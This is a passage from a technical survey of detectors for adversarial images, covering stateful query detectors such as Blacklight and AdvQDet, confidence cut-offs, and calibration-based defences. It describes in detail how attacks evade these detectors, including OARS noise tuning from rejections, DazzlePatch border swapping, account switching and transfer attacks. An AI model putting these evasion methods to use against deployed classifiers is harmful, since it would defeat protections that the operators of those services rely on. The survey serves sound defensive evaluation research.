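$$d_c(x) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j} h\left(\frac{a_j(x) - \mu_{cj}}{\rho_{cj}}\right)$$

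where $a_j(x)$ is the image's own activation, $K$ is the number selected, and $h$ is a function that grows with the size of the difference but limits the influence of extreme values. They used this distance only to make the feature-matched training images described earlier, and the finished detector doesn't compute it. Since those images made the verifier easier to fool, the results say little in favour of signatures as a way to spot attacks.

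At a false-positive rate of 1%, the verifier caught 21.5% of the PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, 24.8% on SVHN and 29.0% on STL-10. It caught 1.4% of the larger L2 attacks on CIFAR-10. If 100 of a million inputs were PGD attacks like those on CIFAR-10, the verifier would catch about 22 and raise 9,999 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 470 would be real.

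## Comparing an input with earlier queries

A detector that judges each image alone lets an attacker make as many attempts as they like. Stateful detection compares each input with earlier queries to find signs of those attempts. This works only against attackers who search for adversarial examples by querying the system, because someone with a copy of the model can search on their own computer.

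### Why attackers send near-copies

A black-box attacker can't compute the gradient of the loss and has to estimate it from the model's answers. An attack called NES, after natural evolution strategies, adds small random noise to the current image $n$ times and computes

$$\nabla_x L \approx \frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x+\sigma u_i)\,u_i$$

where $u_i$ is a random pattern and $\sigma$ sets its strength. Suppose adding one pattern raises the probability of "truck" from 10% to 12%, and subtracting it lowers the probability to 8%. The attacker then moves the image in the direction of that pattern. A CIFAR-10 image can change in 3,072 independent directions, so the attacker averages over many patterns. The noise has to be weak, because the slope further away may be different.

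If the system returns only labels, most small changes to an image leave the output the same, so attackers work at the decision boundary, where the label changes. Many start from a real picture of a truck and move it towards the horse image for as long as the label stays "truck". To find the boundary between two images, they test the midpoint, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the boundary, and repeat. After ten queries, successive test images differ by about a thousandth of the distance between the two starting images.

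*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that, on ImageNet, consecutive queries from three attacks were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary images.

### Distance to the nearest stored queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built a detector on this observation in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. A small neural network, the encoder, first turns each query into 256 numbers. They trained it to give similar numbers to an image and a slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copy, and different numbers to unrelated images. Pixel distance would be easier to evade, because adding 0.05 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image moves it an L2 distance of 2.77 but leaves its content obvious.

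The detector then finds the 50 stored queries from the same account that are closest to the new one, and averages their distances:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{q \in N_{50}(x)} \|E(x) - E(q)\|_2$$

Here $E$ is the encoder and $N_{50}(x)$ is the set of 50 nearest stored queries. The detector flags the query if $s(x)$ is below a threshold. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training set if the whole set were sent in random order. If the detector used three neighbours and a threshold of 1.44, a query at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from them would score 0.3 and be flagged.

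After an alarm, the system closes the account and clears its stored queries, so an attacker needs one account per alarm. A label-only version of NES succeeded every time on CIFAR-10 but took 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 alarms. The Boundary attack, which takes small random steps along the decision boundary, needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288 alarms. Both attacks triggered about one alarm for every 51 queries, the highest rate possible when the system compares each query with 50 neighbours.

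Chen and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack called query blinding, in which the attacker alters each query so that it looks new to the detector but should still get the same label. Their best version used a network trained to make these changes. It succeeded 76% of the time and reduced the alarms to 97, or to 12 when the detector used plain pixel distance instead of its encoder.

### Blacklight's fingerprints

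Blacklight replaces the encoder with hashing, which turns data into a short code that changes unpredictably when the data change. It first rounds each pixel value in steps of 50, on a scale from 0 to 255, so that most tiny changes disappear. It then writes the image as one row of numbers, slides a window along it and hashes the contents of each window. On CIFAR-10 the window covers 20 numbers, which gives 3,053 overlapping windows. Blacklight keeps the 50 largest hashes as the image's fingerprint and rejects a query that shares more than 25 of them with any stored fingerprint.

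Suppose an image has only eight values, the window covers three, and the fingerprint keeps the three largest hashes. The original values are 12, 52, 110, 115, 160, 210, 220 and 30, which round down to steps 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 0. An attacker changes each value by at most 3, giving 14, 49, 112, 113, 157, 208, 222 and 28. Only the second value changes step, from 1 to 0.

| Window | Original contents | Hash | Altered contents | Hash |
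|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 17 | 0, 0, 2 | 39 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 82 | 0, 2, 2 | 23 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 3 | 45 | 2, 2, 3 | 45 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 91 | 2, 3, 4 | 91 |
| 5 | 3, 4, 4 | 8 | 3, 4, 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 4, 4, 0 | 66 | 4, 4, 0 | 66 |

The original's fingerprint is 91, 82 and 66, and the copy's is 91, 66 and 45. They share two of three hashes, so a detector that rejects any input sharing more than half its hashes with an earlier query would reject the copy. Blacklight mixes a secret random number, called a salt, into every hash, so the attacker can't work out which windows will enter the fingerprint.

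Li and colleagues ran five attacks on four image datasets, and Blacklight detected every run, usually within seven queries. The Boundary attack on ImageNet made 48 queries on average before it was detected. When Blacklight rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. At these settings, it flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images.

### Storage, accounts and honest near-copies

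Storing a record of each query takes fairly little space. A Blacklight fingerprint takes 1,600 bytes, so a million queries need about 1.6 gigabytes. The encoder's 256 numbers take 512 bytes per query at 16-bit precision. Chen and colleagues calculated that, at that size, a user who sent 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours would fill 5.5 gigabytes.

Keeping users' images longer than necessary also creates a privacy risk. Storing encodings or salted hashes instead of the images reduces that risk, though an encoding may still reveal something about the image.

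Spreading queries over several accounts defeats a detector that keeps a separate history for each account. When Li and colleagues let attackers switch to a new account after every alarm, between 78% and 100% of attacks on Chen and colleagues' detector succeeded. The detector flagged under 2% of the queries, as expected, because it clears its history after each alarm. Blacklight avoids this problem by comparing each query with earlier queries from all users.

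Blacklight empties its shared history daily because it can't let it grow forever. An attacker could stop at each rejection and continue after the next reset. Li and colleagues estimated that the fastest of their five attacks would need 1,092 resets, or about three years.

Legitimate users who send similar images are a harder problem. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* tested Blacklight on 100 sequences of successive stills from a camera. At the recommended settings for CIFAR-10, Blacklight flagged all 100 sequences. Li and colleagues reported a low false-positive rate, but they measured it on datasets of separate photographs, so it is weak evidence of how often Blacklight would flag legitimate users of a service that receives video.

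Images from different cameras can also match. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues examined AdvQDet, a newer detector with a much stronger encoder. On German traffic signs, it wrongly matched 99.5% of 80 km/h signs with signs of another class. A stricter definition of a match reduced this to 73%. AdvQDet answers a flagged query with the label it gave the closest earlier query, so it could label a driver's image of an 80 km/h sign as a different speed limit.

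### Using rejections to tune the attack

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that an attacker can learn from the detector's rejections, since each one means that a query was too close to an earlier one. Their method, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), uses this information to find the smallest changes that usually avoid rejection.

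For NES on CIFAR-10, the attacker starts with a range of noise strengths from 0.05 to 0.5 and sends 20 noisy copies at the midpoint, 0.275. If the detector rejects too many, the attacker tries about 0.39 next, and otherwise about 0.16. Ten rounds use 200 queries and narrow the range to a small interval. The attacker then estimates gradients with noise of that strength, replacing any noise pattern the detector rejects. OARS tunes the size of each step the same way, and stops the search for the decision boundary before the midpoints get too close together.

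Query blinding had no such feedback. Its alterations tended to be either too small to avoid a match or so large that the answers no longer guided the search. Feng and colleagues tested six attacks against Blacklight, and the unmodified versions all failed every time. The table shows how often the OARS versions succeeded on 100 images and the average number of queries in successful runs.

| Attack | Information used | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
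|---|---|---|---|
| NES | probabilities | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) |
| Square, which changes random square patches | probabilities | 93% (218) | 84% (173) |
| HopSkipJump, which estimates gradients at the boundary | labels | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) |
| QEBA, a HopSkipJump variant with fewer noise directions | labels | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) |
| SurFree, which tries random directions | labels | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) |
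| Boundary | labels | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) |

The NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA attacks had to produce a chosen wrong label, while the others could produce any wrong label. The perturbation budget was 0.05, somewhat larger than the usual 8/255. At the prices commercial image services charge, the detector added from under $1 to about $18 to the cost of an adversarial example.

Feng and colleagues beat Chen and colleagues' detector without OARS. Newer attacks use so few queries that Square succeeded with an average of two accounts and SurFree with three.

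Loosening Blacklight's definition of a match helped little. When Feng and colleagues tried it, the false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the trade-off between detection and false positives, and derives upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of encoders. A defender could also answer flagged queries with random labels, so that the attacker can't tell which ones matched, but an honest user who sends the same photograph twice could then get a wrong answer.

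Randomised attacks can also evade detection without a tuning stage. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes one that Blacklight never detected on ImageNet, although Blacklight detected competing attacks 95% to 100% of the time.

### DazzlePatch and random cropping

Papers on several later detectors reported that no OARS attack succeeded against them. One of these detectors, AdvQDet, uses a version of CLIP, an image encoder trained on pictures and captions, adapted to recognise attacked copies of an image. When Ali and colleagues ran the OARS version of Square against AdvQDet, only the first 3 of 700 queries escaped detection. The rest were flagged, so the attack did not get the feedback it needed to adapt.

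Their own attack, DazzlePatch, cuts out the central 160 by 160 pixels of a 224 by 224 image and places them inside a different photograph for each query, so about half of every query is new. The attacker alters only the centre, averaging the results over three borders before each decision. Once the classifier gives a wrong label, the attack keeps raising the classifier's confidence in that label. Finally, the attacker restores the original border, which brings the whole image back within the perturbation budget.

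The extra confidence matters because restoring the border can also restore the correct label. In one run, the success rate fell from 21% to 13.5% without the extra confidence. The border also has to contain real objects. When it contained random noise instead, AdvQDet flagged 99.6% of queries, apparently because its encoder ignored the noise and compared the centres.

Ali and colleagues tested 200 ImageNet images and restarted failed attacks with new random choices. They also tried a remedy that randomly crops and resizes each query, which tends to remove the borrowed border.

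| Budget (L-infinity) | Restarts | DazzlePatch against AdvQDet | With random cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 21% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 9 | 39% | 21.5% |
| 0.07 | 15 | 54% | 35% |
| 0.09 | 21 | 75.5% | 49% |

The best result used a budget almost three times the usual 8/255 and 22 separate runs, so the 39% at 0.05 is a fairer measure of the attack. AdvQDet also flagged 41% of the queries even in the first run, so a system that closed accounts or alerted staff would have had many chances to intervene. But an attacker who waited for a daily reset between runs would need only about three weeks for all 22.

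Random cropping roughly halved the attack's success rate at 0.05, but the attacker could recover some of the loss. Using a smaller centre, 5,000 queries and averages over 20 borders raised the success rate of a single run from 11% to 17%.

Two other detectors did worse. GWAD, which examines how each query differs from the last, failed against the ordinary Square attack more than 99% of the time at a budget of 0.05. Against QPA, which links similar queries into graphs, a version of Square that changes 150 patches at once succeeded on 67.5% of images at the same budget after four restarts. The designers had tested GWAD only on L2 attacks and QPA mostly on L2 attacks.

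### Following confidence over time

The 2026 paper that tested Blacklight on camera stills proposes a second check to separate attacks from harmless near-copies. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the model's probabilities, or soft labels, should follow a trend during an attack but not across a series of camera stills.

The first phase of the detector finds groups of similar queries. It works much like Blacklight but rounds more coarsely, in steps of 80, and adds randomness to the rounding. Once a group contains at least 15 queries, the second phase takes the class predicted for the first query and lists its probability for every query in order. It then applies the Ljung-Box test, which checks whether values in a series are correlated with earlier ones:

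$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h} \frac{\hat{\rho}_k^2}{n-k}$$

Here $n$ is the length of the series, $\hat{\rho}_k$ is the correlation between values $k$ places apart, and $h$ is the largest gap considered. If the probability of "horse" falls by the same amount at each of 15 queries, the correlation between neighbouring values is 0.8. With $h = 1$, this gives a $Q$ of about 11.7. Fewer than one in 1,000 series without correlation would have a $Q$ this large. The detector flags a group when the p-value is below 0.025.

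In one test, the detector flagged all 100 attack sequences for each dataset and none of 300 harmless ones, including the camera stills. This is much better than Blacklight's result, but the second phase relies on a doubtful assumption. As a truck drives towards a camera, the probability of "truck" may rise smoothly from frame to frame, and the detector could then flag the video as an attack.

An attacker could also adapt to the second phase in ways the paper does not test. With NES, the attacker can send the noisy copies for one gradient estimate in any order, and could mix in harmless near-copies to hide the trend.

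### Does evasion need visibly large changes?

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* argues that an attacker can avoid the first phase only by adding so much noise that the attack becomes useless. As evidence, it reports that the OARS version of HopSkipJump needed about twice as much noise to get past this phase as to get past Blacklight. Neither HopSkipJump nor the Boundary attack succeeded within 50,000 queries on any of 20 images from each dataset.

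The argument is flawed because the perturbation budget limits only the final adversarial example, and the queries that lead to it can look like anything. DazzlePatch replaces half of the picture in every query and still ends within the budget. The paper's own attack on Blacklight also relies on this freedom. It shifts one value in every window by a full rounding step, which changes nearly all the hashes. According to the paper, the resulting adversarial example has little distortion.

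A better argument is that heavily altered queries give answers too unreliable to guide the search. That may be true for some attacks, but the experiment is too weak to establish it, because with no successes on 20 images, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. Both attacks also failed completely against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 in this paper, whereas Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98%. Different settings might explain the gap, but it suggests that the attacks were not working at full strength.

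DazzlePatch might not evade this detector, because it leaves the centre of the image almost the same from query to query. On ImageNet, the first phase samples 75 windows and classifies a query as similar if only eight of them match. An attack that also varied the centre would be a stronger test.

### An attack that needs one query

All of these detectors depend on the attacker sending a series of similar queries. An attacker who trains a substitute model can run the whole search on it and send only the finished image, relying on the attack to transfer to the target model. The 50 nearest stored queries are then unrelated photographs, as they would be for a new clean image, so no choice of encoder or threshold can separate the two on that basis. The detector might notice if the attacker sent the same image again, but only after the first submission had succeeded.

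Chen and colleagues stated this limit and measured how much it matters. They made adversarial examples for one CIFAR-10 network, with a perturbation budget of 0.05, and tested them on another network trained on the same data. The one-step fast gradient sign method succeeded 73.8% of the time. A version of the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded 59.1% of the time when any wrong label counted and 18.8% when the attacker needed a particular one.

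They suggested combining the detector with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples made for several other models. This cut the three rates to 14.4%, 16.4% and 1.0%, but errors on clean images rose from 7.8% to 14.6%. The protection against single queries came entirely from the retrained classifier.

An attacker who doesn't care which image the system gets wrong may not need a substitute. Chen and colleagues' original classifier was 92% accurate, so someone sending it unrelated, unaltered photographs would find a mistake after about 13 on average.

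## Confidence cut-offs

The cheapest evidence about a single image is the confidence that the classifier has already computed. The simplest rule rejects an input when

$$\max_i F(x)_i < \tau$$

where the cut-off $\tau$ is a quantile of the confidences on clean data. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel, who also devised the PCA test on pixels, proposed this rule in 2016 as a baseline for catching ordinary mistakes and inputs unlike the training data.

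A confidence cut-off helps with ordinary mistakes. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, tested one on a CIFAR-10 network, set to reject at most 5% of correctly classified images. It raised accuracy on clean images from 95.4% overall to 98.4% among those accepted. On images altered by ten steps of PGD, accuracy was 0.22% without the cut-off and 0.18% with it. The attack took no account of the cut-off, but PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so it tends to produce errors confident enough to pass.

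### Calibration and temperature

One might hope that the confidence scores are merely inaccurate and need correcting. Chuan Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that modern networks were often overconfident, meaning that they were right less often than their confidence implied. A common measure of this is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts test images into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence $P_k$ with its accuracy $A_k$:

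$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\left|A_k - P_k\right|$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of images in bin $k$ and $N$ is the total number of images. Suppose one bin holds 60 images with an average confidence of 96%, and 54 of them are classified correctly. A second bin holds the other 40 images, with an average confidence of 70%, and 26 of them are classified correctly. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 6 and 5 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.056.

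Guo and colleagues recommended a simple correction called temperature scaling. It divides every logit by a number $T$, fitted on held-out clean data, before applying softmax:

$$F_T(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.94 at a temperature of 1 and 0.74 at a temperature of 2. The label stays the same because dividing every logit by the same positive temperature doesn't change which one is highest.

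With three or more classes, temperature can change which of two inputs gets the higher confidence. At a temperature of 1, logits of 2.2, 0 and 0 give 82% confidence, and logits of 7, 5.55 and 0 give 81%. At a temperature of 2, the first input falls to 60% and the second to 66%. Temperature therefore has some effect on which inputs a cut-off rejects, even if the designer adjusts the cut-off to keep the same false-positive rate.

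Calibration does not protect against an attacker, because it describes averages over clean data. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 10,000 clean images a confidence of 99%, about 100 of its labels are wrong. This does not limit the error rate on inputs from any other source. An attacker could produce 10,000 altered images that the classifier all mislabels with 99% confidence, and the calibration error on clean data would still be zero.

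### Passing the cut-off

Suppose an attacker raises the target's logit until it exceeds each of the other $K-1$ logits by at least $m$. The target's probability is then at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)e^{-m}}$$

With ten classes, a margin of about 6.8 guarantees 99% confidence even in the worst case, where the other nine classes tie. If only one other class comes close, about 4.6 is enough. The attacker can set $\kappa$ to 6.8 in the Carlini-Wagner attack, which usually requires a somewhat larger change to the image. A temperature of 2 would double the required margin, but it would also lower the model's confidence on clean images, so the defender would have to lower the cut-off.

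In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) tested a confidence cut-off, set to reject 1% of correctly classified clean images, against attacks that maximised confidence in a wrong class. On ordinary networks, the error rate was 100% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on SVHN. These rates count only images that the attacker could get past the cut-off.

An upper limit on confidence would reject many clean images along with the very confident errors that such attacks produce, because networks are often almost certain about clean images too. It also wouldn't stop attackers, who can aim for a lower confidence. Confidence changes continuously with the image, so a path from an image barely classified as a "truck" to one classified as a "truck" with 99.9% confidence passes through every value in between. If the system accepts confidences from 70% to 95%, the attacker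 can aim for 85%.

In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) steered confidence in this way by drawing a random target confidence for each CIFAR-100 image and moving the network's output towards it. The attack used only queries, about 69 on average. They kept the label fixed, but some of the images were ones that the network already classified wrongly. Tramèr and colleagues beat a detector with a similar two-sided requirement, which rejected inputs that were too sensitive to noise or too far from the decision boundary. They blended the clean image with a confident adversarial one and searched for a mixture that passed both checks. An attacker could also match the logits of a clean image, which would defeat even a test that looked beyond the top probability.

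### Training the network to be unsure

Stutz and colleagues tried to make confidence informative under attack by changing how the network is trained. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to answer correctly and confidently everywhere within the perturbation budget, but doesn't train it on anything outside that budget. They argued that this confidence doesn't extend sensibly to larger or different perturbations. Their method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), teaches the network to become less confident as the image moves away from the original.

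Half of each training batch is clean. For the other half, the method finds the change $\delta$ within the budget that gives the highest confidence in any wrong class. It then trains the network with cross-entropy towards a mixture of the correct label and a uniform guess:

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda\,\mathrm{onehot}(y) + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

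The term $\mathrm{onehot}(y)$ gives probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to the rest. The experiments used $\rho = 10$, so $\lambda$ is 0.35 for a change of a tenth of the budget, and with ten classes the network should give the correct class a probability of about 41%. At half the budget, $\lambda$ is 0.001 and the target is almost uniform. In use, the system rejects any input whose confidence is below the cut-off, which was about 0.6 on SVHN.

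The table shows error rates among images that the attacker could get accepted. Both networks were trained only on L-infinity changes of up to 0.03 and had a confidence cut-off, which again rejected 1% of correctly classified clean images.

| Attack | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.03 | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
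| L-infinity, 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| L2, 2.0 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |

CCAT also had a much lower error rate on clean CIFAR-10 images after rejection, 6.7% compared with 15.5%. In the same experiments, the full Mahalanobis detector had error rates of 73.0% on SVHN and 94.1% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.03, under attacks that targeted only the classifier and its confidence.

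On SVHN, the most successful single run against CCAT gave an error rate of 23.6%, but taking the worst result for each image over 84 runs raised it to 39.1%. For adversarial training, the two figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues took CCAT's larger gap as evidence that it is harder to attack, but the gap could equally mean that each run was getting stuck, in which case a better search would find more adversarial examples.

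Later tests support the second reading. Pang and colleagues found that CCAT's accuracy on accepted CIFAR-10 images was 51.7% under ordinary PGD, but 34.2% under an attack that tried each wrong class as a target. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023), Chen, Raghuram and colleagues trained CCAT networks by the original recipe and attacked them by searching for confident errors with several step sizes. Compared with the original style of attack, theirs reduced robust accuracy with detection from 43.7% to 27.7% on CIFAR-10, from 64.1% to 45.3% on SVHN, and from 88.5% to 83.2% on MNIST.

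They also tested larger L-infinity changes, which CCAT was supposed to handle well. At twice the training budget, the new attack cut CCAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 38.2% to 8.8%. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.4, CCAT kept 75.5% accuracy, compared with 0% for adversarial training with a confidence cut-off. They didn't repeat the L2 tests, so CCAT's largest reported advantage on CIFAR-10 has not been checked in the same way.

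### Predicting the probability of the true label

Pang and colleagues started from the probability that the network gives to the true label, which they call true confidence. If the network's top probability is above one half, true confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. True confidence equals the top probability when the answer is right, so it is above one half, and when the answer is wrong it can be no more than the remaining probability, which is less than one half.

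A deployed system doesn't know the true label, so Pang and colleagues trained a small extra network $A(x)$, with outputs between 0 and 1, to estimate it. The product of $A(x)$ and the ordinary confidence is the rectified confidence:

$$R(x) = A(x)\,\max_i F(x)_i$$

Training adds a second term to the loss of adversarial training:

$$L(x^*, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}\left(R(x^*),\, F(x^*)_y\right)$$

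where $x^*$ is an attacked training image and BCE is binary cross-entropy, which is lowest when $R$ equals the true confidence. Suppose the network sees an altered horse and gives "truck" 70%, "horse" 20% and "deer" 10%. The ideal $A$ is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, which makes $R$ equal to 0.2. If the extra network says 0.4 instead, $R$ is 0.28 and still far below one half.

By the accompanying theorem, the system can tolerate an error of up to $\xi/2$ in $A$ if it first rejects every input with a confidence of $1/(2-\xi)$ or less. All remaining right answers then have $R$ above one half, and all remaining wrong ones have $R$ below it. With $\xi = 0.5$, for example, $A$ may be off by 0.25 and the first cut-off is two thirds.

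The theorem assumes that the extra network is accurate on the inputs in question, and an attacker will look for inputs where it isn't. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that only some inputs meet the theorem's conditions. In one experiment, around half of the adversarial inputs did. In most of their comparisons, they used $R$ alone, without the first cut-off.

The measured gains were small. Under 100 steps of PGD at the 8/255 budget, accuracy on accepted CIFAR-10 images was 58.2%, compared with 57.3% for adversarial training with an ordinary cut-off. Accuracy was much higher under AutoAttack, at 84.3%. But AutoAttack returns the clean image whenever it fails and isn't designed to make the model confident in its wrong answers, so this result is weak evidence of accuracy against an attacker who knows about the detector.

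Pang and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, including one that searched for the smallest L2 change that would make an image both fool the classifier and score above the median training image. The average change needed was 0.87 to fool the classifier alone and 3.28 to pass their detector as well, compared with 2.42 for a detector based on energy. But most systems would accept far more than half of clean images, so a real attacker would face an easier test. When Chen and colleagues ran their own adaptive attacks within the usual 8/255 limit, rectified confidence had slightly lower robust accuracy than a plain cut-off (48.8% against 50.0%).

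### Checking whether the answer holds nearby

Chen and colleagues proposed a method that uses confidence only indirectly. It takes an adversarially trained classifier and runs a short attack on every input it receives. If $r$ is a small radius, the system looks for the nearby image most likely to change the label:

$$w(x) = \arg\max_{\|\tilde{x}-x\|_\infty \le r} L(\tilde{x}, C(x))$$

The test accepts $x$ if $C(w(x)) = C(x)$ and otherwise rejects it. The classifier is trained with ordinary adversarial training or with TRADES, a variant that balances clean accuracy against robustness. On CIFAR-10, the search for $w(x)$ used ten steps of PGD within a radius of 0.0055, about 1.4/255. At this radius, the test rejected about 5% of correctly classified clean images.

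The check forces the attacker to change the image more. Suppose the nearest image that the classifier does not label "horse" is 7/255 away from a clean horse. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 would normally succeed. With the check, the altered image has to lie at least 1.4/255 inside the wrong region, so it must be at least 8.4/255 from the original, which is over the budget. If the defender's search were perfect, the check would in effect cut the attacker's budget from 8/255 to about 6.6/255.

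To attack the system, Chen and colleagues looked for an image $z$ with a high probability of a wrong class at both $z$ and $w(z)$. The search $w$ has no simple gradient, so they used BPDA. They repeated this for every wrong class and combined the results with other attacks. The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10, all under attacks designed for them. The last column also counts a failure if a change of less than 5% of the 8/255 budget makes the system reject an image.

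| Method | Clean images rejected | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 16/255 | 8/255, tiny changes must not cause rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 0% | 47.6% | 10.8% | 47.6% |
| Adversarial training with confidence cut-off | 13.0% | 50.0% | 10.5% | 49.9% |
| CCAT | 9.1% | 27.7% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Rectified confidence | 12.1% | 48.8% | 11.3% | 48.7% |
| Consistent prediction | 9.6% | 56.7% | 17.1% | 56.7% |

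The last column matters wherever rejecting an input causes problems. An attacker could make the CCAT system reject every test image by changing each image's pixels by no more than 0.4/255, too little for anyone to see. Robust accuracy with detection doesn't count such rejections as failures. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that meets a slightly altered speed-limit sign and has to call for human help.

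Consistent prediction improved on plain adversarial training by about nine points, but it needs ten extra forward and backward passes per input. Its designers ran all the attacks on it and used an approximate gradient, so its true robust accuracy may be lower than reported. AutoAttack alone would have given a robust accuracy of 60.7%. An attacker might also look for images where the defender's ten-step search fails to find a nearby image with a different label.

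### One detector for each class

Some of the robustness of these systems comes from training on attacks against the very score that the cut-off uses. Asymmetrical adversarial training, which Xuwang Yin and colleagues published in 2020, takes this further. It trains one detector $h_i$ for each class. For a training image $x$ of class $y$, it raises $\sigma(h_y(x))$ and lowers

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \sigma\left(h_i(x+\delta)\right) \quad \text{for every } i \neq y$$

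where $\sigma$ converts a score to a number between 0 and 1. The truck detector thus learns to give low scores to horses, even when someone has altered a horse to raise its truck score.

The integrated version uses a separate classifier to choose a label, then runs only the detector for that label. Tramèr and colleagues attacked this system, described earlier, and cut its robust accuracy at a 5% false-positive rate from 30% to 11%.

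The generative version labels an input with the class whose detector scores highest, without using a separate classifier, and rejects the input if that score is too low. The original attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes, which can go up without changing the label. If "horse" scores 3, "truck" 1 and "deer" 0, adding 2 to all of them improves the attacker's loss, but "horse" still scores highest. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a target class and raised its score relative to the highest other score. Once the target scored highest, they raised its score further to pass the cut-off. Repeating this for each wrong class cut robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, which is below what ordinary adversarial training achieves.

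Both versions kept some robustness, unlike most of the detectors that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, probably because each detector had already trained against attempts to raise its own score. Increasing the attack to 200 steps and ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point, so the search doesn't seem to have been stuck. As with other robust networks, raising a detector's score without limiting the change to the input produced a recognisable picture of the detector's class.

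But the training never required the correct class's detector to keep a high score under attack, so an attacker could lower a horse image's "horse" score while raising its "truck" score. Tramèr and colleagues suggested also training each detector on attacked images of its own class.

### Attacks that leave the label alone

A system that relies on confidence has a further weakness, since an attacker can do harm without changing any labels. Obadinma and colleagues studied two basic attacks of this kind. If $k$ is the label the network already gives, the underconfidence attack minimises

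$$F(x')_k - \max_{j \neq k} F(x')_j$$

and the overconfidence attack minimises $1 - F(x')_k$. Both keep a change only if it improves the objective and leaves the label as it was. A third attack combines them, making right answers unsure and wrong answers certain.

On a CIFAR-100 network with 88.1% accuracy, the underconfidence attack cut average confidence from 91.6% to 46.5% and raised the ECE from 0.052 to 0.540, while the combined attack raised the ECE to 0.606. Accuracy didn't change, and each attack needed fewer than 75 queries per image on average. Lowering confidence was easier than raising it. For images that started near 90%, lowering confidence by ten points took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it by the same amount took 36.5.

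If a detector rejects images below 80% confidence, the underconfidence attack would make it reject many correctly classified images, which could overwhelm human reviewers. The classifier mislabelled about 12% of the clean images in this test, and a cut-off would normally catch some of them. With the overconfidence attack, an attacker can choose one of these images and raise the classifier's confidence until the image passes. A test that starts only with correctly classified images would miss this.

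Other detectors were also worse at detecting these changes. On CIFAR-100, the AUC of the Mahalanobis detector was 0.998 against an ordinary black-box attack, 0.902 against the underconfidence version and 0.781 against the overconfidence version. The underconfidence attack lowered the AUC of local intrinsic dimensionality from 0.901 to 0.542, hardly better than guessing. The drop was much smaller for white-box attacks on traffic signs. Obadinma and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, adversarial training and several other remedies, including two of their own, and concluded that serious limitations remained.

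The underconfidence attack leaves the network's confidence well above the minimum, because a tie between the top two classes can leave each of them near 50%. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), which adapts these attacks to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, points out that with $K$ classes the lowest possible top probability is $1/K$. An attack that spread probability over all the classes would lower the network's confidence further.

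### Guarantees under attack

Some researchers have tried to prove limits on how far an attacker can distort confidence. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, give such a limit for each confidence bin of a medical image classifier. For changes of L2 size at most $R$, they bound the gap between accuracy and confidence by

$$\left|\hat{A}_k - \hat{P}_k\right| + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m_k}} + L_k R$$

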